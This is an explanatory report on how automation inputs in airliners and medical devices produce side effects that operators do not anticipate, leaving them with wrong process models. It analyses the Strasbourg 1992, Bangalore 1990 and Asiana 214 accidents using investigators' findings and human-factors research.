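# Unintended side effects of automation actions and the wrong process models they leave in operators

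## What a side effect is and what an operator's process model contains

The operator of an automated system, such as a pilot, driver, ship's watchkeeper or clinician, controls or supervises a computer that carries out the detailed work. An operator gives an instruction to get one particular change, called the instruction's primary effect. The same instruction often produces other changes, called side effects. If the operator does not know about a side effect, their process model (their working picture of what state the system is in and how it will respond) stops matching the system, and the operator bases later decisions on the wrong picture. Most of the evidence comes from airliner cockpits, where researchers began to study the problem closely in the 1990s.

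Leveson's example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) comes from a simulator study of the Airbus A320 by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. Pilots are busy during the approach to an airport, and programming the automation takes a lot of heads-down work, so they often start as soon as air traffic controllers assign them a runway. They enter the data for that approach, including limits on altitude and speed at given points. The controllers may then assign a different runway. The experienced pilots in the study did not know that entering the new runway makes the automation delete all the altitude and speed limits already entered, even though they may still apply.

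| Item | In the automation before the runway change | In the automation after it | In the pilot's process model after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | The one first assigned | The new one | The new one |
| Altitude constraints | Stored as entered | Deleted | Stored as entered |
| Speed constraints | Stored as entered | Deleted | Stored as entered |

The pilot has a reason to check only the runway, where the two columns agree. Nothing has broken, and the pilot pressed the right keys. But if the constraints still apply, somebody has to enter them again, and the pilot believes they are already there.

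The human error in this case is hard to locate. Human-factors researchers, following the psychologist Donald Norman, distinguish slips, which are right intentions badly carried out (such as typing 72 for 27), from mistakes, which are wrong intentions carried out as planned. Entering the new runway is neither a slip nor a mistake. The pilot makes a mistake later, by planning the descent around constraints that no longer exist.

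Leveson also uses Sarter and Woods's distinction between errors of commission, where the operator does something wrong, and errors of omission, where the operator leaves out a required action. In older cockpits most pilot errors were of commission, and pilots repaired most of them quickly, because someone who has just acted tends to check that the intended effect occurred. Studies of more advanced cockpits find mostly errors of omission. Leveson's explanation is that the automation has done something without an explicit instruction, so the pilot is not looking for it. The runway change mixes the two types. The pilot acted and may well have checked for the intended effect, but that check would miss the damage because it is elsewhere.

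### The control loop and the supervisor's two models

The idea of a process model comes from control theory. Any controller, human or machine, needs a model of the thing it controls. In Leveson's account, the model contains the required relationships among the system's variables (the control laws), their current values, and the ways the process can change state. A thermostat has about the smallest model possible. It contains the current temperature, the set temperature, and perhaps a few rules about how heating moves the first towards the second. If the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the heater on. A sensor updates the current temperature in the model as the room warms, and the thermostat switches the heater off at the set temperature. A human controller needs a model with the same kind of content, usually called a mental model in the literature.

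When a computer sits between a person and a process, the control loop gains a second layer. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues describe a human supervisor whose controls send inputs to an automated controller. The automated controller drives actuators that act on the process, and it updates its own model using measurements from sensors. Displays return information to the supervisor. In an aircraft, the supervisor therefore controls the automation directly and the aircraft only indirectly, and has to keep one model of the aircraft and another of the automation that flies it.

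The model of the automation can be the harder one to keep. A flight management system is the computer that plans and guides an airliner's route. To use it, pilots have to know which mode to use when, how to switch between modes and how each mode will fly the aircraft (Rodriguez, *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, master's thesis, 2000, citing Sarter and Woods). Some of this knowledge is about the present, such as what data the computer holds and which mode is active, and some is about rules, such as what pressing a button will do.

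Pilots also update the two models differently. They can read the aircraft's height and speed off the instruments, but much of their updating for the automation is prediction. Leveson describes supervisors forming expectations from what they know of the input and from their existing model of the automation. A pilot who has just entered a runway into the automation infers that the runway has changed and everything else has stayed the same. This is a sensible way to keep track of a machine with a large memory, but it fails whenever the rule behind the prediction is incomplete.

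At the moment of the runway change, only the pilot's model of the automation is wrong. The aircraft can keep flying as the pilot expects until one of the deleted constraints would have affected its flight. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe this delay as typical of automation surprises, events in which the automation does something its operator did not expect. Crews generally noticed the mismatch between their model and the automation when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through a target altitude without levelling off, rather than from displays of what the automation was doing. By then there may be too little time to recover. According to Woods and Sarter, the potential for surprise is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's model has gaps, and feedback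 about present and future behaviour is weak.

### How a process model comes to be wrong

Rodriguez and colleagues describe two ways an operator's process model can be wrong. It can be incorrect or incomplete from the start, or it can start out correct and diverge from the system's actual state because feedback about that state is faulty.

An operator's process model can be wrong from the start. Boeing researchers found in a 2004 report, quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), that some pilots wrongly assume that all vertical navigation modes take their altitude targets from the flight plan. Their mistake comes from extending a rule that holds in some modes to the rest, not from a gauge that misled them about the present situation.

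Leveson traces such errors partly to the way operators learn. Training and written procedures are based on the model the designer had before the system was built. That model is idealised. For example, it gives a valve an average closing time, although real valves vary. The system as built differs somewhat from the model and changes over the years, and the manuals are updated late. Operators learn about these differences from experience, and sometimes their model becomes better than the designer's.

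The documents can be wrong too. Rodriguez and colleagues compared what a pilot's guide would lead a pilot to expect with the specification of a flight management system. The two differed on the conditions that trigger the change from cruise to early descent, so a pilot who had learned the guide by heart would still have had a wrong model. (The researchers based the system on that of the MD-11 airliner but made up much of the detail, so the discrepancy is an illustration and not a finding about the real aircraft.)

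For the second route, Leveson describes a launch control system being designed at NASA that let an operator turn alarms off temporarily without the display showing that they were off. After a shift change, a new operator who understands the system perfectly may still take silence to mean that all is well. In a nuclear power plant, engineers replaced an analog alarm display with a digital one that did the same job. The old display's screens went blank when it failed, so the operators saw at once that something was wrong, but the new display's screens froze when it failed, and the operators went on looking at a plausible picture.

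The runway change involves both routes. The pilots did not know the rule that a new runway clears the constraints, so their picture of the stored data became wrong as soon as they changed the runway. The distinction between the rule and the data matters because a clear message that the constraints had gone would correct the pilot's picture of the data every time, whether or not the pilot ever learned the rule.

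A wrong process model causes harm through the controller's actions or failures to act. Leveson lists four forms of unsafe control: giving an unsafe command, not giving a required command, giving a command at the wrong time, and stopping control too soon or continuing it too long. Failing to re-enter the constraints is an example of the second form. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) describes the same sequence for mode confusion, from an inaccurate mental model to an inappropriate control action to a loss.

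### A definition in symbols

In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) define an unintended side effect as an additional effect, which operators do not anticipate, of an action meant to have one effect. For their analysis, they divide the system's response to each operator input into a primary effect and several secondary ones. The notation below is this report's own but follows that division.

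Let s be the state of the system and a an input from the operator. Then:

- E(s,a) is the set of everything that changes when the operator gives input a in state s. Each member is a variable together with its new value.
- P(a) is the primary effect, the change that a is meant to produce.
- K(s,a) is the set of changes that the operator expects.

The side effects are E(s,a) ∖ P(a), everything that changes except the primary effect. The unmodelled side effects are E(s,a) ∖ K(s,a), everything that changes except what the operator expects. If the operator expects at least the primary effect, the second set is a subset of the first.

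In the runway case, a is the entry of a new runway and s is a state with constraints already stored. E(s,a) contains the new runway and the deletions of the altitude and speed constraints. P(a) and K(s,a) contain only the new runway, so both deletions are unmodelled side effects. E has to depend on s as well as a, because the same entry changes only the runway when no constraints are stored. A pilot could make the entry many times in that state, watch it work, and become more confident in the wrong rule that it changes only the runway.

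The operator cannot see the state s directly, so K depends on s only through the operator's beliefs about it. A side effect can therefore go unmodelled even when the operator knows the rule that produces it. For example, a captain may know that a runway change clears the constraints but not know that the first officer has just entered some. The captain then doesn't expect the runway change to delete anything, but it deletes the first officer's constraints.

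Many side effects are useful, and the definition does not require them to be harmful. Joshi and colleagues mention a system that switches itself on when the operator selects one of its functions, and another that clears data that are no longer valid. The deletion of constraints may have begun as a convenience of the second kind, since a new runway can make the old limits wrong. Leveson allows that the designers may have had good reason for the deletion, but sometimes the old limits still apply.

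Joshi and colleagues point out that the absence of a side effect can also confuse an operator who expects it as a natural consequence of the action. The set K(s,a) ∖ E(s,a) contains the effects that the operator expected but did not get. For example, an operator used to equipment that starts up whenever someone selects a function will be misled by a unit that needs a separate switch. Removing a side effect from an existing design can therefore cause new errors among operators who had learned to rely on it.

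E contains only changes in the variables an analyst chose to include in the state. If the analyst leaves out the stored constraints, the runway change appears to have no side effects.

### Modes and the six design features

Many side effects involve modes, which are mutually exclusive ways a system can behave. The active mode often determines what an input will do. Leveson lists four general types. Controller operating modes group related behaviour of the automation, such as normal running, fault handling and shutdown. Supervisory modes specify who or what controls a component, such as the pilot or another computer. Display modes affect what a screen shows and how to read it. Operating modes of the controlled process describe what that process is doing, such as whether a mobile robot is travelling or working.

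Joshi and colleagues use the term "mode confusion" when an operator either is wrong about which mode the system is in or knows the mode but misunderstands what it does. They call a mode hidden if it changes how the system responds but no display shows it.

In 1997 Leveson and colleagues, building on the work of Sarter and Woods, identified six design features that can lead to mode confusion. Rodriguez and colleagues list them.

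| Design feature | How it can mislead the operator |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same entry or message means different things in different modes |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar tasks call for different actions, or a response that usually comes fails to come |
| Indirect mode change | The automation changes mode without an explicit command from the operator |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The displays do not show the present state, or the change that is about to come |
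| Operator authority limit | The automation restricts what the operator can command, and the operator does not know whether the limit is in force |
| Unintended side effect | An input meant to change one thing changes another as well |

The list is a guide to where to look for mode confusion. Its premise, as Joshi and colleagues state it, is that certain design features are more likely than others to cause mode confusion, and the studies by Sarter and Woods support this. Rodriguez and colleagues leave it to human-factors experts to judge whether a particular instance will confuse anyone.

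The features also overlap. Inconsistent behaviour, for example, can easily teach operators a wrong K. Leveson cites a protection function on the A320 that was present in every configuration of the automation except one, the mode the autopilot was in before an accident. A pilot who learned from the other configurations would expect protection in that one too.

Side effects overlap most closely with indirect mode changes, but only side effects require operator input. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a case without such input, in which an aircraft gains speed while descending along a programmed path. If it exceeds the speed limit 750 feet above the altitude where that limit begins, the flight management system levels the aircraft off and enters an overspeed mode. The descent resumes once the speed is three knots under the limit. The pilot sees a message about the speed limit, but the mode display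 stays the same throughout. This indirect mode change is poorly announced, but it is not a side effect because the pilot did nothing to trigger it.

Leveson's account of what can trigger a mode change also includes the operator entering data, such as a target altitude. The entry may change the mode every time, or only when the automation or the aircraft is in a particular state. Such a change is both a side effect and an indirect mode change. In another case on her list, the operator selects one mode and the automation does something else, so the primary effect is missing and an unrequested change may occur instead. The runway change is a side effect that involves no mode change.

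An unmodelled mode change is potentially worse than a deleted number such as a speed constraint, which leaves the pilot wrong about one item of data. A pilot who is wrong about the mode may also be wrong about what the next input will do, because the mode is part of s and every later E(s,a) can depend on it.

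## How entering data or choosing a mode changes something else

Software can link an input to a further change in several ways. New data may clear related data. On the A320, for example, entering a new runway clears the altitude and speed limits. A new target value may change the mode, so a pilot who enters an altitude may also change how the aircraft gets there. A mode change in one controller may also change the mode of another. This is often necessary on an airliner because the separate controllers for lateral path (left and right), vertical path and engine thrust all act on the same aircraft.

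Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, give the example of an action on the lateral guidance that has unexpected consequences for the vertical guidance. They model the pattern as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark the current states and move when an event occurs. Each variable has two tokens, one for the autopilot's actual state and one for the state the pilot has reason to believe in. When the pilot changes variable A, both tokens for A move, because pilots know what they have just done. The action also changes variable B, but only the autopilot's token for B moves. The pilot may then attempt something that makes sense only in B's old state. Their simulator experiment with ten pilots tested automatic mode changes, not this pattern, so it does not show how often such a side effect misleads a pilot.

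### What triggers a mode change

Leveson lists four ways to trigger a mode change, one of which has three variants. The examples below come from the A320 and from an experimental autopilot that Pizziol and colleagues designed. In the A320's altitude capture mode, the automation levels the aircraft off as it nears the selected altitude. In its open descent mode, the engines go to idle and the aircraft descends regardless of any programmed altitude limits.

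| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator explicitly selects a new mode | The pilot selects a lower altitude and pulls the altitude knob to start an open descent |
| The operator enters data or a command that always changes the mode | The button that changes the A320's lateral mode also changes its vertical mode |
| The operator enters data or a command that changes the mode only when the automation is in a particular state | The pilot selects a lower altitude during altitude capture, and open descent starts |
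| The operator enters data or a command that changes the mode only when the controlled system or its surroundings are in a particular state | The pilot of a descending aircraft enters a target altitude above it, and the experimental autopilot levels off |
| The operator does nothing, and the automation changes mode because the controlled system has changed | The aircraft nears the selected altitude, and altitude capture starts |
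| The operator selects one mode and the automation does something else | The pilot selects a descent while the target altitude is above the aircraft, and the experimental autopilot levels off |

The triggers can also work in sequence. Altitude capture starts without any pilot action at the time, and it puts the automation into the state in which selecting a lower altitude has a side effect. To predict that effect, the pilot must have noticed that capture had started. A similar sequence on another airliner, the MD-88, became a test case for methods of searching specifications.

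### Why designers build such couplings

Designers may have good reasons for some side effects, such as reducing the number of inputs a pilot has to make. A pilot on approach has little time to look down at a keypad, and one button that sets two related modes saves a step. Leveson does not say what the good reasons might be, so this one is inferred from the couplings themselves.

Another reason is to remove stale data, such as the limits entered for the old runway. The designer has to judge which is worse, the aircraft following a limit that no longer applies or having no limit where it still needs one, and which error the pilot is more likely to catch.

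The strongest reason for changing one mode when the pilot selects another is that some combinations of modes do not work. In a descent, the main controls are the engines and the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down. If the elevator holds a chosen rate of descent, the engines have to hold the airspeed. If the engines stay at idle, the elevator has to hold the airspeed, and the aircraft descends at whatever rate results. If the elevator and engine controllers both controlled the airspeed, they could work against each other, and if neither did, the speed would drift.

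*Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* (Bhat, 1990) includes a crew manual bulletin with the A320's version of this rule. Whenever the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) uses pitch to reach or hold a speed, the autothrust (the system that controls the engines) keeps the thrust fixed at either idle or maximum climb.

Designers therefore can't always leave the thrust mode unchanged when a pilot changes the vertical mode, but they can choose which inputs change both modes. Once a pilot replaces the altitude that the aircraft was capturing, the software must switch to another vertical mode, but that mode doesn't have to idle the engines. The A320's pairing of lateral and vertical modes looks even more like a design choice, and Leveson suggests separating them as one possible remedy.

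She doubts that a general call for fewer or simpler modes is realistic. Simpler modes often reduce precision or efficiency, or conflict with what different customers want. She also thinks some complexity is accidental and designers could remove it without giving up any capability.

### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon hit a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), 87 of the 96 people on board died. The aircraft had begun its descent at about the correct distance from the airport, but its descent rate settled at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the roughly 800 the approach required.

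The A320's pilots could set the course and the descent with paired modes, so changing the lateral mode also changed the vertical mode. One pair was heading, the direction the nose points, and vertical speed in feet per minute. The other was track, the direction of travel over the ground, and flight path angle in degrees.

Leveson, drawing on Sarter and Woods, describes how this could have misled the crew. They had set the automation to fly a track and a flight path angle. An air traffic controller then gave them headings to steer, and they may have switched to heading mode to enter those headings.

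| Crew's input | In the automation afterwards | In the crew's process model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Select track and flight path angle | Track; flight path angle | Track; flight path angle |
| Press the button to get heading mode | Heading; vertical speed | Heading; flight path angle |
| Enter "33" for the descent | Heading; descend at 3,300 feet per minute | Heading; descend at 3.3 degrees |

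The side effect is in the second row, where E(s,a), the set of actual changes, contains a new lateral mode and a new vertical mode, but K(s,a), the set of expected changes, contains only the lateral one. Entering "33" sets the descent target, as the crew intended, and need not have any side effect of its own. But the vertical mode they don't know about gives the number a different meaning. Leveson classes this as an input-related interface error, in which the software interprets an entered value differently from how the user meant it.

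The two meanings differ by a factor of four. Take a ground speed of 140 knots as an example. A nautical mile is about 6,076 feet, so the aircraft covers

140 × 6,076 ÷ 60 ≈ 14,180 feet per minute.

On a path 3.3 degrees below the horizontal, it descends at

14,180 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet per minute.

At 3,300 feet per minute and the same ground speed, the path slopes down at about 13 degrees. The aircraft loses 55 feet every second instead of about 14.

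Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* states as fact that the crew were trying to program an angle of 3.3 degrees and did not notice that the aircraft was in the heading and vertical speed modes. The official investigation Commission was more cautious, writing in its chapter on *Direct Causes of the Accident* that it could not establish the reason for the high descent rate with any degree of certainty.

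The Commission called two explanations "quite probable". One was that the crew misunderstood the vertical mode because they either forgot to change the pair of modes or did not change it properly. The other was that a pilot set the wrong value, perhaps by mechanically dialling a number from the briefing. The Commission considered a fault in the control panel very improbable but could not rule it out.

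A forgotten mode change fits Leveson's sequence, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the crew were in heading and vertical speed all along and forgot to switch before entering an angle. They would still have been confused about the mode, but not because of an earlier side effect. The Commission's chapter *Facts Established by the Investigation* states that the pair of modes was almost certainly heading and vertical speed, and that it did not change between the final turn and the crash. It does not list an earlier switch away from track and flight path angle. The evidence therefore supports a mode mix-up as one of two likely causes of the crash, and the side effect as one possible cause of the mix-up.

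The Commission did fault the design more generally. It thought the way pilots gave the autopilot vertical commands could have played a part, because it made certain errors more likely, especially under a sudden heavy workload. The crew had such a workload because the controller's headings had not brought the aircraft onto the approach track in time. The pilots had to correct their course, prepare the aircraft for landing and start the descent at the same time, and both were concentrating on the lateral path.

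The captain had only 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61, but the captain had caught an excessive descent rate before. In December 1991, he was flying another A320 that was levelling off from an open descent when its descent rate rose to 5,000 feet per minute, and he overrode the autopilot. The airline and the manufacturer could not explain the event. His response suggests that he could recognise and correct a descent that was much too fast, at least when he was watching for it.

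### Bangalore, 1990

Two years earlier, on 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 came down in clear weather on a golf course short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. Captain C.A. Fernandez was flying by hand while the autothrust controlled the engines. Captain S.S. Gopujkar was supervising Fernandez's first route check towards qualifying as an A320 captain.

The central question is how the aircraft came to be in open descent so close to the ground. Leveson gives three ways into that mode:

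- pulling the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude;
- pulling the speed knob while the aircraft is in a mode called expedite;
- selecting a lower altitude during altitude capture.

The last of these is suspected at Bangalore. On her account, the pilot cannot have realised that the aircraft was within 200 feet of an altitude selected earlier, close enough to trigger altitude capture. He may therefore not have expected his selection to change the mode.

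| Event | In the automation | In the pilots' process model, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Steady descent | Vertical speed mode; engines hold the airspeed | The same |
| Aircraft nears an altitude selected earlier | Altitude capture; engines hold the airspeed | Vertical speed mode; engines hold the airspeed |
| A pilot selects a lower altitude | Open descent; engines at idle | Vertical speed mode; engines hold the airspeed |

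The inquiry led by Justice Bhat, a High Court judge, supports the first part of this sequence. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation published his findings with the government's comments in *Indian Airlines Accident Report*. The flight data recorder showed altitude capture starting about 38 seconds before the first impact, so the court inferred that the crew had earlier selected an altitude close to 3,300 feet. Two seconds after capture began, Fernandez asked for a descent rate of 700 feet per minute. The court had no doubt that the aircraft was in open descent by 25 seconds before impact.

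The recorder did not store the selected altitude, and Bhat concluded that the cause of the change to open descent could not be identified. But the government thought that Gopujkar had most probably turned the altitude knob instead of the nearby vertical speed knob, selecting an altitude of 700 feet instead of a descent rate of 700 feet per minute. The runway at Bangalore is about 2,870 feet above sea level, so this target would have been more than 2,000 feet below it.

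In Leveson's account, the pilot selects a lower altitude without knowing what else the selection will do, whereas in the government's version he selects it by accident, by turning the wrong knob. The coupling between altitude selection and descent mode made that slip much more dangerous. On Leveson's list, selecting a lower altitude outside altitude capture does not by itself start an open descent, so the same slip a few seconds earlier might only have left the wrong altitude set on the panel.

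Bhat also considered that Gopujkar might have reached for the altitude knob on purpose, to set the altitude for a go-around (an abandoned landing), and then dialled 700 because Fernandez had just said it. Or he might have turned the correct knob but failed to follow the procedure that altitude capture required. The crew had not set the go-around altitude, which was 6,000 feet. The government pointed out that setting it would have prevented the accident, because the aircraft could not enter open descent while below the selected altitude.

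Fernandez was flying by hand and raising the nose to stay on the approach path. With the engines at idle, the airspeed fell from 132 to 106 knots in 26 seconds, and the aircraft sank below the path. Leveson's account does not match the inquiry. She writes that the automation, without engine power, had to descend too fast to maintain the selected speed. Open descent works roughly like that only when the autopilot is flying or the pilot follows the flight director.

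In open descent, the automation relies on the elevator to hold the airspeed. Fernandez was using the elevator to hold the path, which would make sense if the engines were holding the airspeed. For those seconds, nothing was controlling the airspeed. The bulletin in Bhat's report had warned that if a pilot on a visual approach does not follow the flight director in this mode, the thrust stays at idle and the speed falls until an automatic protection applies full power.

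The autothrust depended on the flight directors. If both pilots' flight directors had been off, the engines would have gone back to controlling the airspeed. In Leveson's account, the pilot flying had switched his off and assumed that his colleague would do the same. His colleague never did, and each pilot could see only his own flight director's status. Open descent then started when a pilot selected the lower altitude.

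The inquiry gives a different order of events. According to a technical analysis in Bhat's report, both flight directors were on until about 21 seconds before impact, when Fernandez switched his off with the aircraft already in open descent. The court found that one of the pilots had, in all probability, tried to switch off the second flight director about four seconds later. It stayed on, which confused Gopujkar. The government agreed with this finding. The crew may therefore have tried to use the link between the flight directors and the engines and not got the effect they expected. That would count against Leveson's suggestion of a coordination failure in which each pilot held a different picture. According to the court, switching both flight directors off between about 18 and 13 seconds before impact would have prevented the crash.

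Leveson also says the pilot discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact. The inquiry suggests the crew knew the mode earlier. A few seconds after the mode engaged, Gopujkar remarked that Fernandez was "descending on idle/open descent", and the two then spent what Bhat called crucial seconds checking the flight directors and autopilots for the cause. If Fernandez switched off his flight director during that search, they knew the mode at least 21 seconds before impact.

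Bhat saw no sign that the crew were aware of the falling airspeed. Eight seconds before impact, at 136 feet above the ground and 109 knots, Fernandez said "Hey, we are going down". The court concluded that the crew could have saved the aircraft by applying full thrust manually until about ten seconds before impact. The automatic protection applied full power about six seconds before impact, too late for the engines to respond. The crew had corrected their idea of the mode in time, but either had not worked out what it meant for the engines and the airspeed or had not acted on it.

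The display showed the mode, but in green, and no warning sounded when the autothrust reduced the engines to idle during an approach. The court recommended replacing the vertical speed knob with a wheel that moved up and down, so that pilots would not mistake it for the altitude knob. Airbus later modified the A320 so that its engines would go back to controlling airspeed if the aircraft became too slow on final approach.

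### The operating-room device

Richard Cook, a physician, and his colleagues found the same kind of coupling in a medical device. As Leveson describes it, the device has two modes, warm-up and normal, and starts in warm-up when switched on. It also returns to warm-up if the operator adjusts either of two particular settings in normal mode. It does not show which mode it is in or that the mode has changed.

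If the operator adjusts one of those settings, x, during warm-up, E(s,a) contains only the new value of x. If the operator makes the same adjustment in normal mode, E(s,a) also contains the change to warm-up. An operator who does not know the rule expects only the new value in both cases, and no display shows the mode change. The A320 crews had their modes on a display, but here the operator has to know the rule and remember what state the device was in before the last adjustment.

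Designers may have had a sensible reason for the return to warm-up. A device might need time to reach a new setting, and alarms meant for steady running could go off needlessly in the meantime. That would justify treating the alarms differently for a while, but not hiding the change from the operator.

The controls have different effects in the two modes, so the operator's next input may not do what they expect. The alarm messages also change their meaning. Four conditions can set off an alarm, but the device has only two messages. If each message stands for one condition in warm-up and another in normal mode, an operator who knows the mode can tell exactly what is wrong, but one who wrongly believes the device is in normal mode will identify a specific condition that is the wrong one. Leveson calls this an output-related error, since the operator misreads the device's output. At Strasbourg,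 if the mode explanation is right, the problem was with input, because the crew's entry did not have the effect they intended.

Leveson does not report any injury from the device. Cook also co-wrote *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), which treats deficiencies in computerised devices as latent failures, meaning faults that can exist in a system for a long time without causing an accident. One reason this could happen with the device is that an operator who has unknowingly put it back into warm-up may finish the procedure safely, provided that no alarm sounds and they do not use a control whose effect has changed.

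## How taking over one function switches off or resets another

An operator who takes over part of an automated task usually keeps relying on the automation for the rest. A pilot who pulls the engines back to idle may still expect the automation to add power if the aircraft gets too slow. On some aircraft, doing this can also switch off the low-speed protection, and the pilot may not know it is off.

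Constraints deleted by a runway change stay deleted until somebody enters them again, but a function suspended by an override may come back when the operator lets go of a control, a timer runs out or somebody changes another setting. An operator who knows which function an override suspends can still be wrong about when it will resume. On the Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco in 2013, the pilot expected automatic speed control to resume, and it didn't. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots could stop an automatic nose-down command, but it could start again five seconds later.

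### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an A320 captain retraining on the 777 and had 33 hours on the type, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. An experienced 777 captain, on his first flight as an instructor, sat beside him, and a first officer observed from the seat behind.

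Like the A320, the 777 can hold an airspeed with either the engines or the elevator. The autothrottle (Boeing's counterpart to the A320's autothrust) uses the engines to do this in speed mode, and the autopilot uses the elevator in some other modes. The autothrottle also has a hold mode, in which its motors have no power and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them.

*Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* (Albright, 2020) reprints the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) detailed reconstruction of the crash. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. The pilot flying had set the altitude selector to the go-around altitude, 3,000 feet. To lose height faster, he selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. Because that altitude was above the aircraft, the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot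 and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into hold.

| Time | Event | What was controlling the airspeed | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:10 | Crew lowers the selected speed to 152 knots | Autothrottle, in speed mode | 174 |
| 11:26:26 | Pilot selects flight level change; a climb begins | Autopilot, by pitching the nose | 172 |
| 11:26:29 | Pilot disconnects the autopilot | No automatic system | 169 |
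| 11:26:33 | Thrust levers reach idle; autothrottle goes into hold | No automatic system | 165 five seconds later |
| 11:27:15 | Aircraft passes 500 feet | No automatic system | 137, the selected approach speed |
| 11:27:31 | Aircraft passes 219 feet | No automatic system | 122 |
| 11:27:43 | Instructor pushes the levers forward | The instructor | About 110 |
| 11:27:50 | Aircraft hits the seawall | The instructor | 106 |

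In the pilot flying's process model, the autothrottle controlled the airspeed the whole way down. He told investigators that it would maintain the selected speed as long as it was on, and that it would take over again when a pilot who had overridden the levers released them. He also expected it to add power at a minimum speed, as the A320's protection does. He admitted that he was not confident he understood the system.

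Two of his inputs had effects he did not expect. Selecting flight level change took the autothrottle out of speed mode and produced a climb instead of a steeper descent. He could see the levers moving forward, and he pulled them back within about three seconds. This gave him the idle thrust he wanted but also switched the autothrottle to hold mode. Because he got the thrust he wanted, he had no reason to look for another effect. In the notation used earlier, E(s,a) for this second input contained idle thrust and the change to hold mode, and K(s,a) contained only idle thrust.

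He was also wrong about what would end the override. According to the NTSB's description of the system, the autothrottle leaves hold mode under any of these conditions:

- the aircraft reaches the selected altitude;
- the pilot engages a new autopilot or autothrottle mode;
- the pilot turns off the autothrottle's arming switches;
- the pilot pushes the thrust past its limit;
- the autopilot is off and both flight directors are off too.

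Releasing the levers is not on the list.

Five minutes before the override, on the same approach, the aircraft was descending in flight level change with the autothrottle in hold. At 11:23:57 the pilot selected a rate of descent instead, which also returned the autothrottle to speed mode and restored automatic speed control. Because the input was meant to manage the descent, a pilot could easily miss this side effect. As with runway changes when no constraints are stored, uneventful episodes like this could make a pilot more confident in the wrong rule.

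The crew nearly met the last condition on the list, which might have prevented the crash. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then turning the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on. Because the autopilot was already off, turning both flight directors off, even briefly, would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode. At 11:26:43 the pilot flying's flight director went off, but the other one stayed on. Both pilots said afterwards that they had followed the practice, but the recorded data show that the two switches were never off together. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concludes that the autothrottle would have held the approach speed of 137 knots if they had been.

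At Bangalore, a second flight director also stayed on, and the crew may have been trying to use a similar link. Nothing in the Asiana evidence suggests that the Asiana pilots saw the switches as a way to restore speed control. The NTSB's presentation on the accident, *Operational Factors*, notes that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the reset. The Asiana practice therefore gave pilots a protection that they could unknowingly lose by skipping a step.

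Hold mode also disabled a second safeguard, which pilots call autothrottle "wake-up". Cox, the NTSB's operational factors investigator on the case, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that this function switches the autothrottle on if the airspeed stays below a threshold for one second. With the flaps set for landing, the threshold was 8 knots below this flight's reference landing speed of 132 knots, or 124 knots. Nineteen seconds before impact, the aircraft was down to 122 knots. That fits Cox's estimate, reported in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, that a working wake-up function would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact. He said this might have prevented the accident.

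### The dispute over the 777's design

Cox explains that pilots of older aircraft had to disconnect the autothrottle to adjust the thrust for a moment. Boeing designed hold mode so that they could move the levers and the system would stop driving them. An autothrottle that kept pushing against the pilot's hand would also be dangerous. But this does not explain why the low-speed protection had to stop as well, or why the override had to continue after the pilot let go of the levers.

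Boeing and Asiana gave the NTSB opposing accounts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014), Asiana argued that the autothrottle had major design flaws that misled the pilots. Boeing replied that the autothrottle had worked properly and that the pilots were solely to blame. Boeing said in its submission, quoted by Claims Journal (2014), that all the aircraft's systems were functioning as expected and did not contribute to the accident. A Boeing spokesman added that the crew would have avoided the crash by abandoning the landing, as Asiana's procedures required.

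Boeing was correct that the automation worked exactly as designed, and Cox agrees. But that doesn't settle whether the design was at fault, because a function that works perfectly can still help cause an accident if pilots commonly misunderstand how it is supposed to behave.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed and their late decision to go around. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot flight director systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. It attributed the deactivation to the pilot's "faulty mental model" and called for a simpler design and better training. Boeing strongly rejected the finding about the systems' complexity, according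 to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*.

There is good evidence that others shared this pilot's misunderstanding. Investigators asked four Asiana instructor captains what the autothrottle would do after a pilot pulled the levers back in roughly these circumstances. Two correctly answered that it would go into hold and stay there until the pilot selected another mode. One did not know, and one thought it would stay in speed mode and advance the levers again once the pilot let go. A simulator instructor who had been training Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 did not learn until Boeing updated the manual in 2012 that hold mode removed low-speed protection.

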